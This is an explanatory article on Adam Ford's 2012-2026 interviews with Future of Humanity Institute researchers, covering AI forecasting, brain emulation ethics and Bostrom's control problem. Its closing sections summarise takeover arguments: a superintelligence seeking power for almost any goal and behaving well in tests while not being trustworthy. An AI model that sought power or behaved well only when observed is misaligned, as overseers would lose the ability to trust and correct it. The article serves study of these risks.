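# Adam Ford's Interviews with Future of Humanity Institute Researchers on Superintelligence

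## Adam Ford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford recordings of 2012

Adam Ford is an Australian interviewer who films conversations with scientists, philosophers and futurists for his online series Science, Technology and the Future. Some of its best-known guests worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 until 2024. Ford recorded its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and two of Bostrom's colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong. The recordings begin in December 2012, at an Oxford conference on the future of artificial intelligence, and run to 2026. They deal mostly with superintelligence: whether anyone can predict when it will arrive, whether computer copies of human brains might come first, and how its makers could control it.

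Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not an AGI because it could only play chess. A program that could learn both chess and tax law, and also write a decent obituary, would be much closer.

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that was far better than any human at physics, engineering, strategy and persuasion would qualify.

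An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In a 2022 lecture, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described it more simply as the risk of an event that could "destroy the entire future". The standard example is an asteroid big enough to kill everyone. The Black Death was terrible but does not count, because Europe recovered.

### An interviewer with a large archive

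A biography on the website of Skepticon, an Australian sceptics' convention, describes Ford as a data architect, analyst, engineer and "grass roots journalist" who has helped to organise conferences in Australia, the United States and China. He convenes Future Day, an annual event on 1 March for thinking about the future. He also runs a discussion group with the same name as the series, Science Technology and the Future, which has 6,745 members listed on Meetup.

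The best early measure of the archive's size comes from Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, who wrote about being filmed by Ford in a short 2013 blog post, *Adam Ford Interview*. He found 506 videos by Ford on YouTube and more on Vimeo, almost all of them conversations with futurists. The figure counts uploads, not people or separate interviews, but it still shows that Ford was a very productive amateur who interviewed a wide range of people.

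Ford's interviews can be long, and they wander. In 2020 he talked to the AI researcher Joscha Bach about GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and posted the recording with sixty timed headings, the last of them more than two hours in. The headings start with what AI still lacked and go on to symbol grounding, the perception of colour and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations). One, at an hour and 23 minutes, is about whether we can build AI that shares our purposes. The list shows which topics came up but gives little indication of what anyone concluded, and many of Ford's recordings have no fuller written record.

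Ford also has his own views on superintelligence. *How Superintelligent AI Will Likely Transform Our Future* (2022), a Lifeboat News announcement of one of his talks, includes his prediction that progress in AI "will likely be explosive" and will matter more than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He also planned to discuss how machines might gain real understanding within a decade or two. The announcement came nine years after the Oxford conference, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2012. Still, viewers should probably expect a host who takes superintelligence seriously and is more likely to ask his guests to explain it than to ask whether the whole subject is a mistake.

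### Why philosophers were discussing superintelligence

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, on an initial three-year term, with money from the author and businessman James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account of what followed, though Sandberg was an insider and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He writes that the idea was to bring philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together to work on the biggest questions facing civilisation, and to protect them from the ordinary pressures of an academic career.

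FHI's first large project was the EU-funded ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and dealt with the ethics of improving human abilities, especially mental ones. AI was not yet the institute's main focus. The group had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they had to seek grants for work that other academics would recognise. Even so, Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and 5 books that the group published between November 2005 and July 2007, though he concedes that some of this output may have served the grants more than the mission.

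FHI came to study superintelligence through its work on catastrophe. In 2008 it ran a conference on global catastrophic risks, with AI as one of several topics. The next year Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a research project and then into a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which came out in 2014. An internal study group on AGI read the work in progress and produced its own papers.

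FHI's interest in AI predated the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Deep learning came to wide attention in the autumn of 2012, when a Toronto network won an image-recognition contest, three years after Bostrom's chapter began to grow. FHI looked at AI because it tried to find important questions that other people were neglecting, start work on them, and hand them on once a field existed. Bostrom wrote in a progress report of April 2006 that the group concentrated on questions "amenable to analysis" where new insight would do the most good. The questions of what a machine much cleverer than its makers might do, and how they could restrain it, seemed to fit that description, and a philosopher could start on them without a laboratory.

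The obvious weakness of this approach was that nobody had such a machine to test the arguments on. FHI did have some contact with the people building AI, however. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke at FHI's first conference on the subject, in January 2011, where participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*.

The three men Ford recorded had different backgrounds. Bostrom's was in physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy, according to his profile at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which lists existential risk first among his fields. Sandberg arrived in Oxford in 2006 to work on the ENHANCE project and moved to FHI in 2007, according to the faculty's page *Anders Sandberg*. He and Bostrom wrote FHI's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model of a particular brain from a scan detailed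 enough for the model to behave as the original does.

FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in the same role a year later. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summarises Armstrong's research as an attempt to define the goals an AI might have and to map humanity's "partially defined values" into them. He had earlier worked on comparing existential risks.

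### The Winter Intelligence conference

In December 2012 FHI hosted two meetings at St Anne's College, Oxford, jointly called Winter Intelligence. The first, AGI-12, was the fifth in an annual series for researchers trying to build general intelligence. PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* advertised it as the first in the series to be held in Britain, in the centenary year of Alan Turing's birth. The second, AGI-Impacts, followed on 10 and 11 December and was about what would happen if those researchers succeeded.

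It made sense to hold the two events together, because the people worried about the results of AGI had hardly any meetings of their own, while those building it already had a conference. Anyone who stayed the full four days would hear both groups. The keynote speakers were similarly mixed. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and historian of cognitive science, opened AGI-12 with a lecture on creativity. Angelo Cangelosi worked on robots that learn as children do, David Hanson built humanoid robots, and Bostrom represented FHI.

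According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the Oxford Martin School's notice for AGI-Impacts, the organisers wanted to know how best to predict the impact of intelligent and superintelligent machines, which lines of research to pursue or avoid, and how to make advanced systems safe and predictable. They hoped to lay the foundations for studying methods of control that engineers could implement. They also asked how to ensure scientific rigour in what they called "this non-experimental academic field". The Singularity Institute, an American organisation that worked on the risks of AI, offered $1,000 for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI.

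The conference was a modest operation by later standards. Less than three weeks beforehand, Sandberg was still offering members of a local transhumanist mailing list free entry if they would register delegates and keep the talks running (*Volunteers for AGI12?*, 2012). In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial to the conference papers, the philosopher Vincent Müller recalls that he and Bostrom led the academic side, with support from Armstrong, Sandberg and their colleague Toby Ord. The papers filled a special volume of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. One came from a Hungarian language technology group, which had presented work on putting bounds on the impact of AGI, according to SZTAKI's *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013).

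A peer-reviewed volume was useful because the subject had so little standing. *AI existential safety*, the effort to keep AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction, had a long history by then but was barely an established discipline. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* traces that history from "pure speculation" to rigorous study, and the Oxford meeting falls somewhere in the middle.

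### Ford's two jobs in Oxford

Ford filmed and edited conference talks for FHI, and also recorded his own interviews while so many suitable people were in one town. The difference between the talks and the interviews matters because speakers chose their questions, prepared their arguments and often wrote papers to go with them, whereas interviewees improvised answers to Ford's questions.

FHI released the first talks early in 2013. A post on the forum LessWrong, *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, lists five. Armstrong gave *Predicting AI… or Failing to*, and Sandberg gave *Ethics and Impact of Brain Emulations*. Carl Shulman also discussed emulations, asking whether people could use untrusted ones to build trusted ones. Miles Brundage spoke on the limits and dangers of machine ethics, and Steve Omohundro spoke on autonomous technology and the good of humanity.

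This was only a fraction of the programme. When a forum member asked about the rest, FHI replied that more recordings would follow as Ford edited them, probably only those with the best recording quality, and that his own YouTube channel would also carry many interviews. The filmed record of the conference is therefore a selection based on recording quality as well as content.

Ford interviewed Hanson outside Christ Church, one of the Oxford colleges, late on a freezing afternoon, and later cut the conversation to 31 minutes. *Adam Ford Interview* lists eleven topics, including utopia, dystopia, mythology, escapism, whole brain emulation and the risks of different paths of growth. That leaves an average of less than three minutes for each. The interview is a lively introduction to Hanson's opinions, but nobody can defend a contested claim about brain emulation in that time, and it would be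 unfair to judge the claim on that basis.

Ford also sought out guests from outside FHI. Bruce Schneier, a security expert and cryptographer, noted on his website that Ford had interviewed him at the conference, under the title *Privacy, Security, & the Future*. At St Anne's, Ford interviewed Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who had held chairs in AI and cognitive science at Sussex and then Birmingham. *Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2013 post by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reproduces Ford's description of the Sloman interview. The description covers Sloman's career and his work with the biologist Jackie Chappell on the evolution of intelligence, but not what he told Ford.

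### What Ford recorded, and when

For the three FHI researchers, the dated recordings are these. A talk here means a conference lecture that Ford filmed.

| Date | Researcher | Kind | Title or subject | What survives in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Stuart Armstrong | Talk | *Predicting AI… or Failing to* | Title, on the list of FHI's videos |
| December 2012 | Anders Sandberg | Talk | *Ethics and Impact of Brain Emulations* | Title, on the same list |
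| December 2012 | Nick Bostrom | Talk | The control problem: how the makers of a superintelligence can ensure that it does what they intend | Notice of him as a keynote speaker; his 2014 book treats the subject at length |
| 2012 | Nick Bostrom | Interview | Superintelligence | Ford's remark in 2025 that he had last interviewed Bostrom in 2012 |
| Posted March 2026 | Anders Sandberg, with Joscha Bach | Interview | *AI, Consciousness and the Cyborg Leviathan* | Title and Ford's description |

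The last entry, which appears in Lifeboat News' *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg* (2026), belongs to a later series of interviews that began in 2022. No panel with any of the three can be securely dated to 2012. Ford may well have interviewed Armstrong and Sandberg that December too, since FHI expected many interviews on his channel. But the titles on FHI's list are of lectures, so it would be a mistake to quote either as a conversation with Ford.

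The dates on the recordings need the same care. The opening credits of the conference videos gave the year as 2013 until Ford corrected them. FHI held no Winter Intelligence conference in the winter of 2013, so a video labelled 2013 almost certainly shows the December 2012 meeting. Upload dates can be much further from the date of filming. In June 2020 Ford released a panel discussion on technology in the home and told viewers that he had filmed it in Melbourne in 2011. Where he gives no such notice, the upload date establishes only the latest date the conversation could have taken place.

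Ford does not appear to have interviewed Bostrom when *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, although the book made Bostrom famous well beyond philosophy and an interview to mark its release would seem natural. In 2025, Ford said he had last interviewed Bostrom in 2012. He may have misremembered, but it would take a dated recording to show that.

A real interview from the following year may have added to the confusion. On 5 September 2015 Ford interviewed the philosopher John Danaher about the book's arguments, including the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Danaher announced the interview on his blog as *Interview about Superintelligence, the Orthogonality Thesis and AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2015). In it he raised some of his criticisms of Bostrom's framework. He also advised viewers to skip about five minutes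 in the middle, where Ford's internet connection dropped out.

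## Predicting AI and emulating brains: Armstrong and Sandberg in 2012

Armstrong's lecture at the Oxford conference, *Predicting AI… or Failing to*, was about whether anyone can say when AGI will arrive. No transcript of it seems to exist, and there is no known interview in which Ford asked Armstrong about prediction. But Armstrong made the same argument that year in a paper with Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, titled *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). He also presented the study at the 2012 Singularity Summit, and a full transcript of that talk survives as *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012).

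### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Two Singularity Institute researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature back to the 1950s and collected 257 predictions about AI. Only 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year by which the predictor thought AI was 50% likely. He had to use his own judgement on phrases like "within thirty years". He told the Summit audience that the process was somewhat subjective and invited them to look at the data and make their own estimates.

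The dates were all over the place. Gaps of fifty years between one prediction and another were common, and seven predictions fell beyond 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that forecasters always say AI is 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make the work seem worthwhile and too far off to embarrass anyone soon. The data fit the second joke better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same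 pattern.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because any collection of failed predictions will consist mostly of short-term ones. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would take a century could not yet have been proved wrong in 2012.

### Why Armstrong expected experts to do badly

Armstrong had reasons to expect AI forecasts to be poor before he looked at any. Psychologists such as James Shanteau had found that experts tend to do well when they face the same task repeatedly, can break it into parts, and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Someone who predicted in 2012 that AGI would arrive in 2040 could expect no feedback for decades, and was predicting the arrival of a kind of machine that nobody had built.

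Some predictors tried to base their dates on something measurable, usually Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They worked out when computers would match the brain in operations per second and expected AGI at about that time. Armstrong objected that they had solved an easier problem than the one they were asked about. FHI distinguished between "grind", work that gets done if enough people spend long enough on it, and "insight", which nobody can schedule. Making the next Michael Bay blockbuster takes grind, whereas proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had then been open for over 150 years, required insight. Making chips faster is also grind, but working out how to get intelligence from them may require insight.

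When a member of the Summit audience asked Armstrong whether he was making a sceptic's case that AI is far off, he replied that people should increase their uncertainty "in both directions", because a crucial insight might arrive the next day. His own 80% range for AGI was roughly 5 to 100 years, or about 2017 to 2112, which is too wide to be much use for planning. But if he meant the remaining 20% to be split equally between the two ends, he was giving AGI about a one in ten chance of arriving by 2017, and hardly anyone at the time would have called that sceptical.

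Armstrong, Sotala and their FHI colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a second paper for the conference proceedings, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2013). It consists of five case studies, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the founders of the field hoped for great progress in a few months. The three authors again found experts overconfident, and also found that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

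### The spreadsheet error

The most striking claim in the 2012 paper, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had been using the data for other purposes. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she pointed out that the published data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had relied on a column that recorded how each predictor arrived at a date, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated what experts thought could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups.

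Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and put it down to a misunderstanding between the authors about what the data meant. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what kind of person had made them. Grace published his results:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
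| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were about twice as likely as ordinary AI researchers to put AI 10 to 25 years away, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which group was more accurate. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but the data are sparse, and the tendency is slight among ordinary AI researchers.

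As Sotala noted, the error does not affect the rest of the argument. Experts disagreed with each other by decades, many of their past predictions had failed, and the psychology of expertise gave no reason to expect better. That seems enough to support wider error bars. However, Armstrong gave the talk in Ford's recording more than three years before Grace published the correction, so any comparison he makes in it between experts and non-experts would be unreliable.

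### How forecasters have done since

The best recent test of AI forecasts comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, who reviewed 18 months of them, including his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

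Forecasters did worst on unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, almost thirty years before that estimate. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Armstrong had said that nobody could predict when this sort of event would happen.

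Other forecasts have held up better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for that year with the results and finds that most were close. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. A few people instead overestimated progress. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as they had described, and later revised that to about 75%.

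Most of these are forecasts of test scores a year or two ahead, so they don't settle whether 5 to 100 years was a sensible range for AGI. They do support Armstrong's point about feedback. Todd learned within months that he had been too cautious about the trend, and his forecasts improved once he corrected for it. Nobody predicting AGI in the 1970s could have done that. Armstrong was also right to insist on uncertainty in both directions, since many more of the recent errors came from expecting too little than from expecting too much.

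### Whole brain emulation, step by step

Armstrong thought the forecasts about whole brain emulation, which came mainly from his colleague Sandberg, were much better than the rest. FHI's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007 with neuroscientists and experts on scanning and computing. It treats emulation as a series of engineering tasks, each with measurable progress.

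The central idea is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, much as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. They would need to know what each part does and how the parts connect, but not why the whole produces traits such as a sense of humour. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour.

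The work has three stages:

- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin sections and image all of them. The workshop's consensus was that each point in the image would have to measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
- **Interpretation.** Software corrects distortions in the images, traces each neuron from one section to the next, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimates how each one behaves.
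- **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model from moment to moment, connected to a virtual body in a virtual environment.

The hard question is how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop participants chose something between levels 4 and 6. The table gives the roadmap's requirements for emulating a human brain at those levels. Processing power is in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces those figures. The dates are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy that much processing power, first if supercomputer trends continued and then if progress followed the trend for ordinary computers.

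| Level | What the model includes | Storage (terabytes) | Processing (FLOPS) | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Neurons, their connections and when they fire | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |

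If level 4 turns out to be too crude and the model needs level 5, the processing requirement rises 10,000-fold. That takes slightly more than 13 doublings, or about 27 years at one doubling every two years. The roadmap's dates for ordinary computers are 26 years apart because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a slightly shorter doubling time. On their faster supercomputer trend, the wait is 14 years.

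A disagreement about what goes on inside a neuron can therefore move the predicted date of emulation by decades. Sandberg also ran computer simulations of when emulation might arrive, using three scenarios, and Armstrong told the Summit that the possible dates were spread over the whole century. He argued that if the best forecast in the field was that uncertain, forecasts of AGI should be at least as uncertain.

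The whole plan also depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some level don't matter. Computers have this property, so you can emulate an old games console by tracking its bits, without modelling the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water lacks it, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains are like turbulent water in this way, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

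### How to treat an emulation that might suffer

Sandberg's lecture *Ethics and Impact of Brain Emulations*, which Ford filmed, was about what we would owe to an emulation if somebody built one. The closest published work is *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014), which appeared in the same journal as the conference papers. The ethical problem arises long before anyone emulates a human, because researchers will start with animals. An accurate virtual mouse would be an ideal laboratory animal and could spare many real ones. But if it behaves like a mouse because it reproduces all the relevant processes in a mouse's brain, it may also feel pain as a mouse does.

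As BioEdge quotes him, Sandberg answers that we should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. For example, researchers should not perform an experiment on a virtual mouse if it would be too cruel to perform on a real one.

In a 2015 TEDx talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg took up the objection that a virtual mouse is just numbers in a computer, and that simulated pain should no more hurt than a simulated rainstorm gets anything wet. He replied that since we cannot know, it is better to be safe than sorry. This argument doesn't require him to show that the virtual mouse is conscious. An unnecessary rule would waste some of researchers' time, but ignoring the possibility of consciousness could mean torturing an animal, and perhaps thousands of copies of it.

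This reply is convincing where precautions are easy to take, as some might be. In an interview that MacSurfer carried, Sandberg suggested that modellers could give emulations virtual painkillers far better than real ones, since anyone able to build a brain that suffers should know enough to bypass its pain centres. The reply is less convincing where caution would delay work that could spare real animals. Sandberg is aware of this trade-off. According to Gizmodo, he told another audience that building accurate virtual animals would probably require experiments on living ones.

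Death is also more complicated for emulations. If someone destroyed an emulation and then restored it from a backup, it would lose only the memories it had formed since the backup. Sandberg called such cases "partial deaths" in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* and thought they seemed less bad than ordinary death. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is mainly a problem of institutional design rather than individual ethics. That seems right, because a considerate researcher can't protect an emulation from the next person who gets hold of the file.

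### What researchers can emulate in 2026

The most advanced attempts so far involve fruit flies. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, demonstrated a virtual fly that walks and grooms itself, controlled by 139,255 simulated neurons. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. It is a level 4 model in the roadmap's terms and falls well short of Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating a species, which includes the full capacity to learn. Under the principle of analogy, Eon has only a modest obligation to treat the virtual fly no worse than a real one.

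In September the American research centre HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners released a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. It covers over 166,000 neurons, by Tom's Hardware's count, including the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body. Within days people had connected it to video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into these demonstrations and found that in most of those whose code he could find, the wiring did not carry signals all the way from the senses to movement. "We have not uploaded flies", Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

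He explains that a wiring map records how many synapses connect one neuron to another, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take or how each neuron responds to them. Modellers have to guess these values or fit them to data. That weakens Armstrong's case for treating emulation as grind. Better microscopes and more proofreaders will produce more maps, but turning a map into a working brain may take some of the insight that Armstrong thought nobody could predict.

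It is also hard to tell when a model works. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly, although a worm has no legs and its wiring cannot contain information about how to walk. So realistic movement is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between copying behaviour and copying its causes matters in practice to anyone testing a virtual fly.

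Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that computers were already fast enough to simulate a fly's brain, so computing power, the part of the roadmap with the most precise dates, has not held up fly brain emulation. Researchers still had to scan a fly's brain and trace its wiring. Proofreading alone took 33 person-years for the first complete map, according to Mineault. Using the roadmap's round figure of 100 billion neurons, a human brain has about 700,000 times as many as Eon's fly.

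*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world are directly pursuing brain emulation. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom named AI as a technology that might overtake brain emulation. AI now solves mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, while the best virtual fly can't remember where it has been, so copies of human brains are very unlikely to come first.

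## The control problem: Bostrom from the 2012 recordings to the 2014 book

Bostrom's lecture at the Oxford conference was about the control problem, or how to make a superintelligence do as its makers intend. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) posted Ford's recording the following June. IEET's notice, *The SuperIntelligence Control Problem* (2013), describes a talk about self-improving machines and what anyone can predict about them once they are free to act in the outside world.

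Ford also interviewed Bostrom in 2012, about existential risks from AI and about the simulation argument, which Bostrom had published in 2003. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things must be true:

- Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed computer simulations of people like their ancestors.
- Almost none of the civilisations that could run such simulations choose to run many of them.
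- We are almost certainly living in a simulation ourselves.

If many civilisations ran many simulations, simulated people would vastly outnumber everyone else, and we would have no good reason to think we weren't simulated. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of the three propositions is true.

No transcript of the talk or the interview seems to exist. The closest substitute is a question session that Bostrom held with the Oxford Transhumanists on 10 October 2011, which was not one of Ford's interviews. Bostrom was already writing *Superintelligence*, and his answers covered much of its argument. He said that humans dominate the other large animals because of their brains, and that a few small changes in our ancestors may account for the difference. A machine that surpassed us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees might gain a similar advantage over us.

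Bostrom develops this into a longer argument in the book. He claims that a machine could go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, that its intelligence would not guarantee decent goals, that most goals would give it reasons to seek power, and that its good behaviour in tests would prove little.

### A fast gain in capability

Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review by one of the speakers Ford had filmed in Oxford, gives it as follows:

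rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard further progress is. At first, human researchers supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next.

What happens then depends on recalcitrance. Suppose effort is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. In a 1996 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, imagined a version of the last case in which the first doubling takes two years,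 the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, which would fit infinitely many doublings into four years. Goertzel (2015) quotes the passage in *Superintelligence*, a long response to Bostrom. Goertzel is an AGI researcher who had organised the AGI-Impacts conference with Bostrom.

Nobody knew which case was realistic, and Brundage collects three reasons to doubt the dramatic ones. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might stall AI research, which could also explain why whales have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that extra funding makes a technology improve faster. Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it, and no one project is likely to outpace the rest of the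 world.

Ford interviewed Grace in July 2014, the month Bostrom's book came out in Britain. His description of the recording, *Artificial Intelligence, Anthropics & Cause Prioritization* (Grace and Ford, 2014), mentions animal rights, the optimisation of algorithms and what a superintelligence would value, but not the book. Grace published her doubts about the crossover point that October, and she may or may not have raised them with Ford.

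Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher who first became interested in AI by reading *Superintelligence*, later became a careful critic of the book. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought the classic arguments took for granted a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world and then, over perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a machine about as capable as a person at nearly everything. Bostrom had argued at length for a later jump from such a machine to superintelligence, but much less for the first jump.

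Garfinkel thought a smoother path was more plausible. AI would take over a few more tasks each year, so the first system that could do everything a person can would already be far better than people at most of it. It would also arrive in a world full of other powerful systems. By then, people would have seen smaller failures and practised fixing them.

One objection to Garfinkel is that gradual progress can still be too fast for anyone to keep up with. He accepted part of this, and gave climate change as an example of a problem that people saw coming and still handled badly. AI in 2026 looks much more like his smooth path than like a brain in a box, but it is progressing very quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models and found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming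 harder to measure. The difficulty of measurement counts against Garfinkel's optimism, because people can only prepare for gradual change if they can tell how far it has gone.

The crossover point may not be far off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the AI company Anthropic, including that its own model, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. That share is well short of most of the work. However, METR, the evaluation group that Kinniment and colleagues belong to, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe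 from those models was low.

### Intelligence without good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that it shouldn't harm us, as some people hope. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Brundage gives the example of someone as intelligent as Einstein whose only final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person is unlikely to exist, but the idea isn't contradictory, and a machine's designer doesn't have to start from human motives.

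The thesis is only about what is possible. Goertzel complained that people treated arguments that terrible outcomes were possible as if they showed that such outcomes were likely. He also thought that Bostrom's worries applied to one design, a machine built to maximise a reward, and not to AI in general. This second complaint is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because AI companies rely on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed this kind of training to improve safety. Goertzel still has a point, because a model trained with rewards need not have reward as its only goal.

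John Danaher, whom Ford interviewed about the book in September 2015, had a more philosophical objection. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. The orthogonality thesis fits his view that reason can help you get what you want but can't determine what you want. Other philosophers think that some goals are irrational in themselves. If they are right, and if being intelligent includes being rational in their sense, no superintelligence could want only to count grass. In his viewing notes, *Interview about Superintelligence, the Orthogonality Thesis and AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Danaher admits that he fumbled Hume's example on camera and didn't quite do justice to these theories of rationality.

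Bostrom's defence in the book is that he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not in that richer sense. This seems good enough for his purposes, since a philosopher's refusal to call a machine rational wouldn't stop it from taking over the world.

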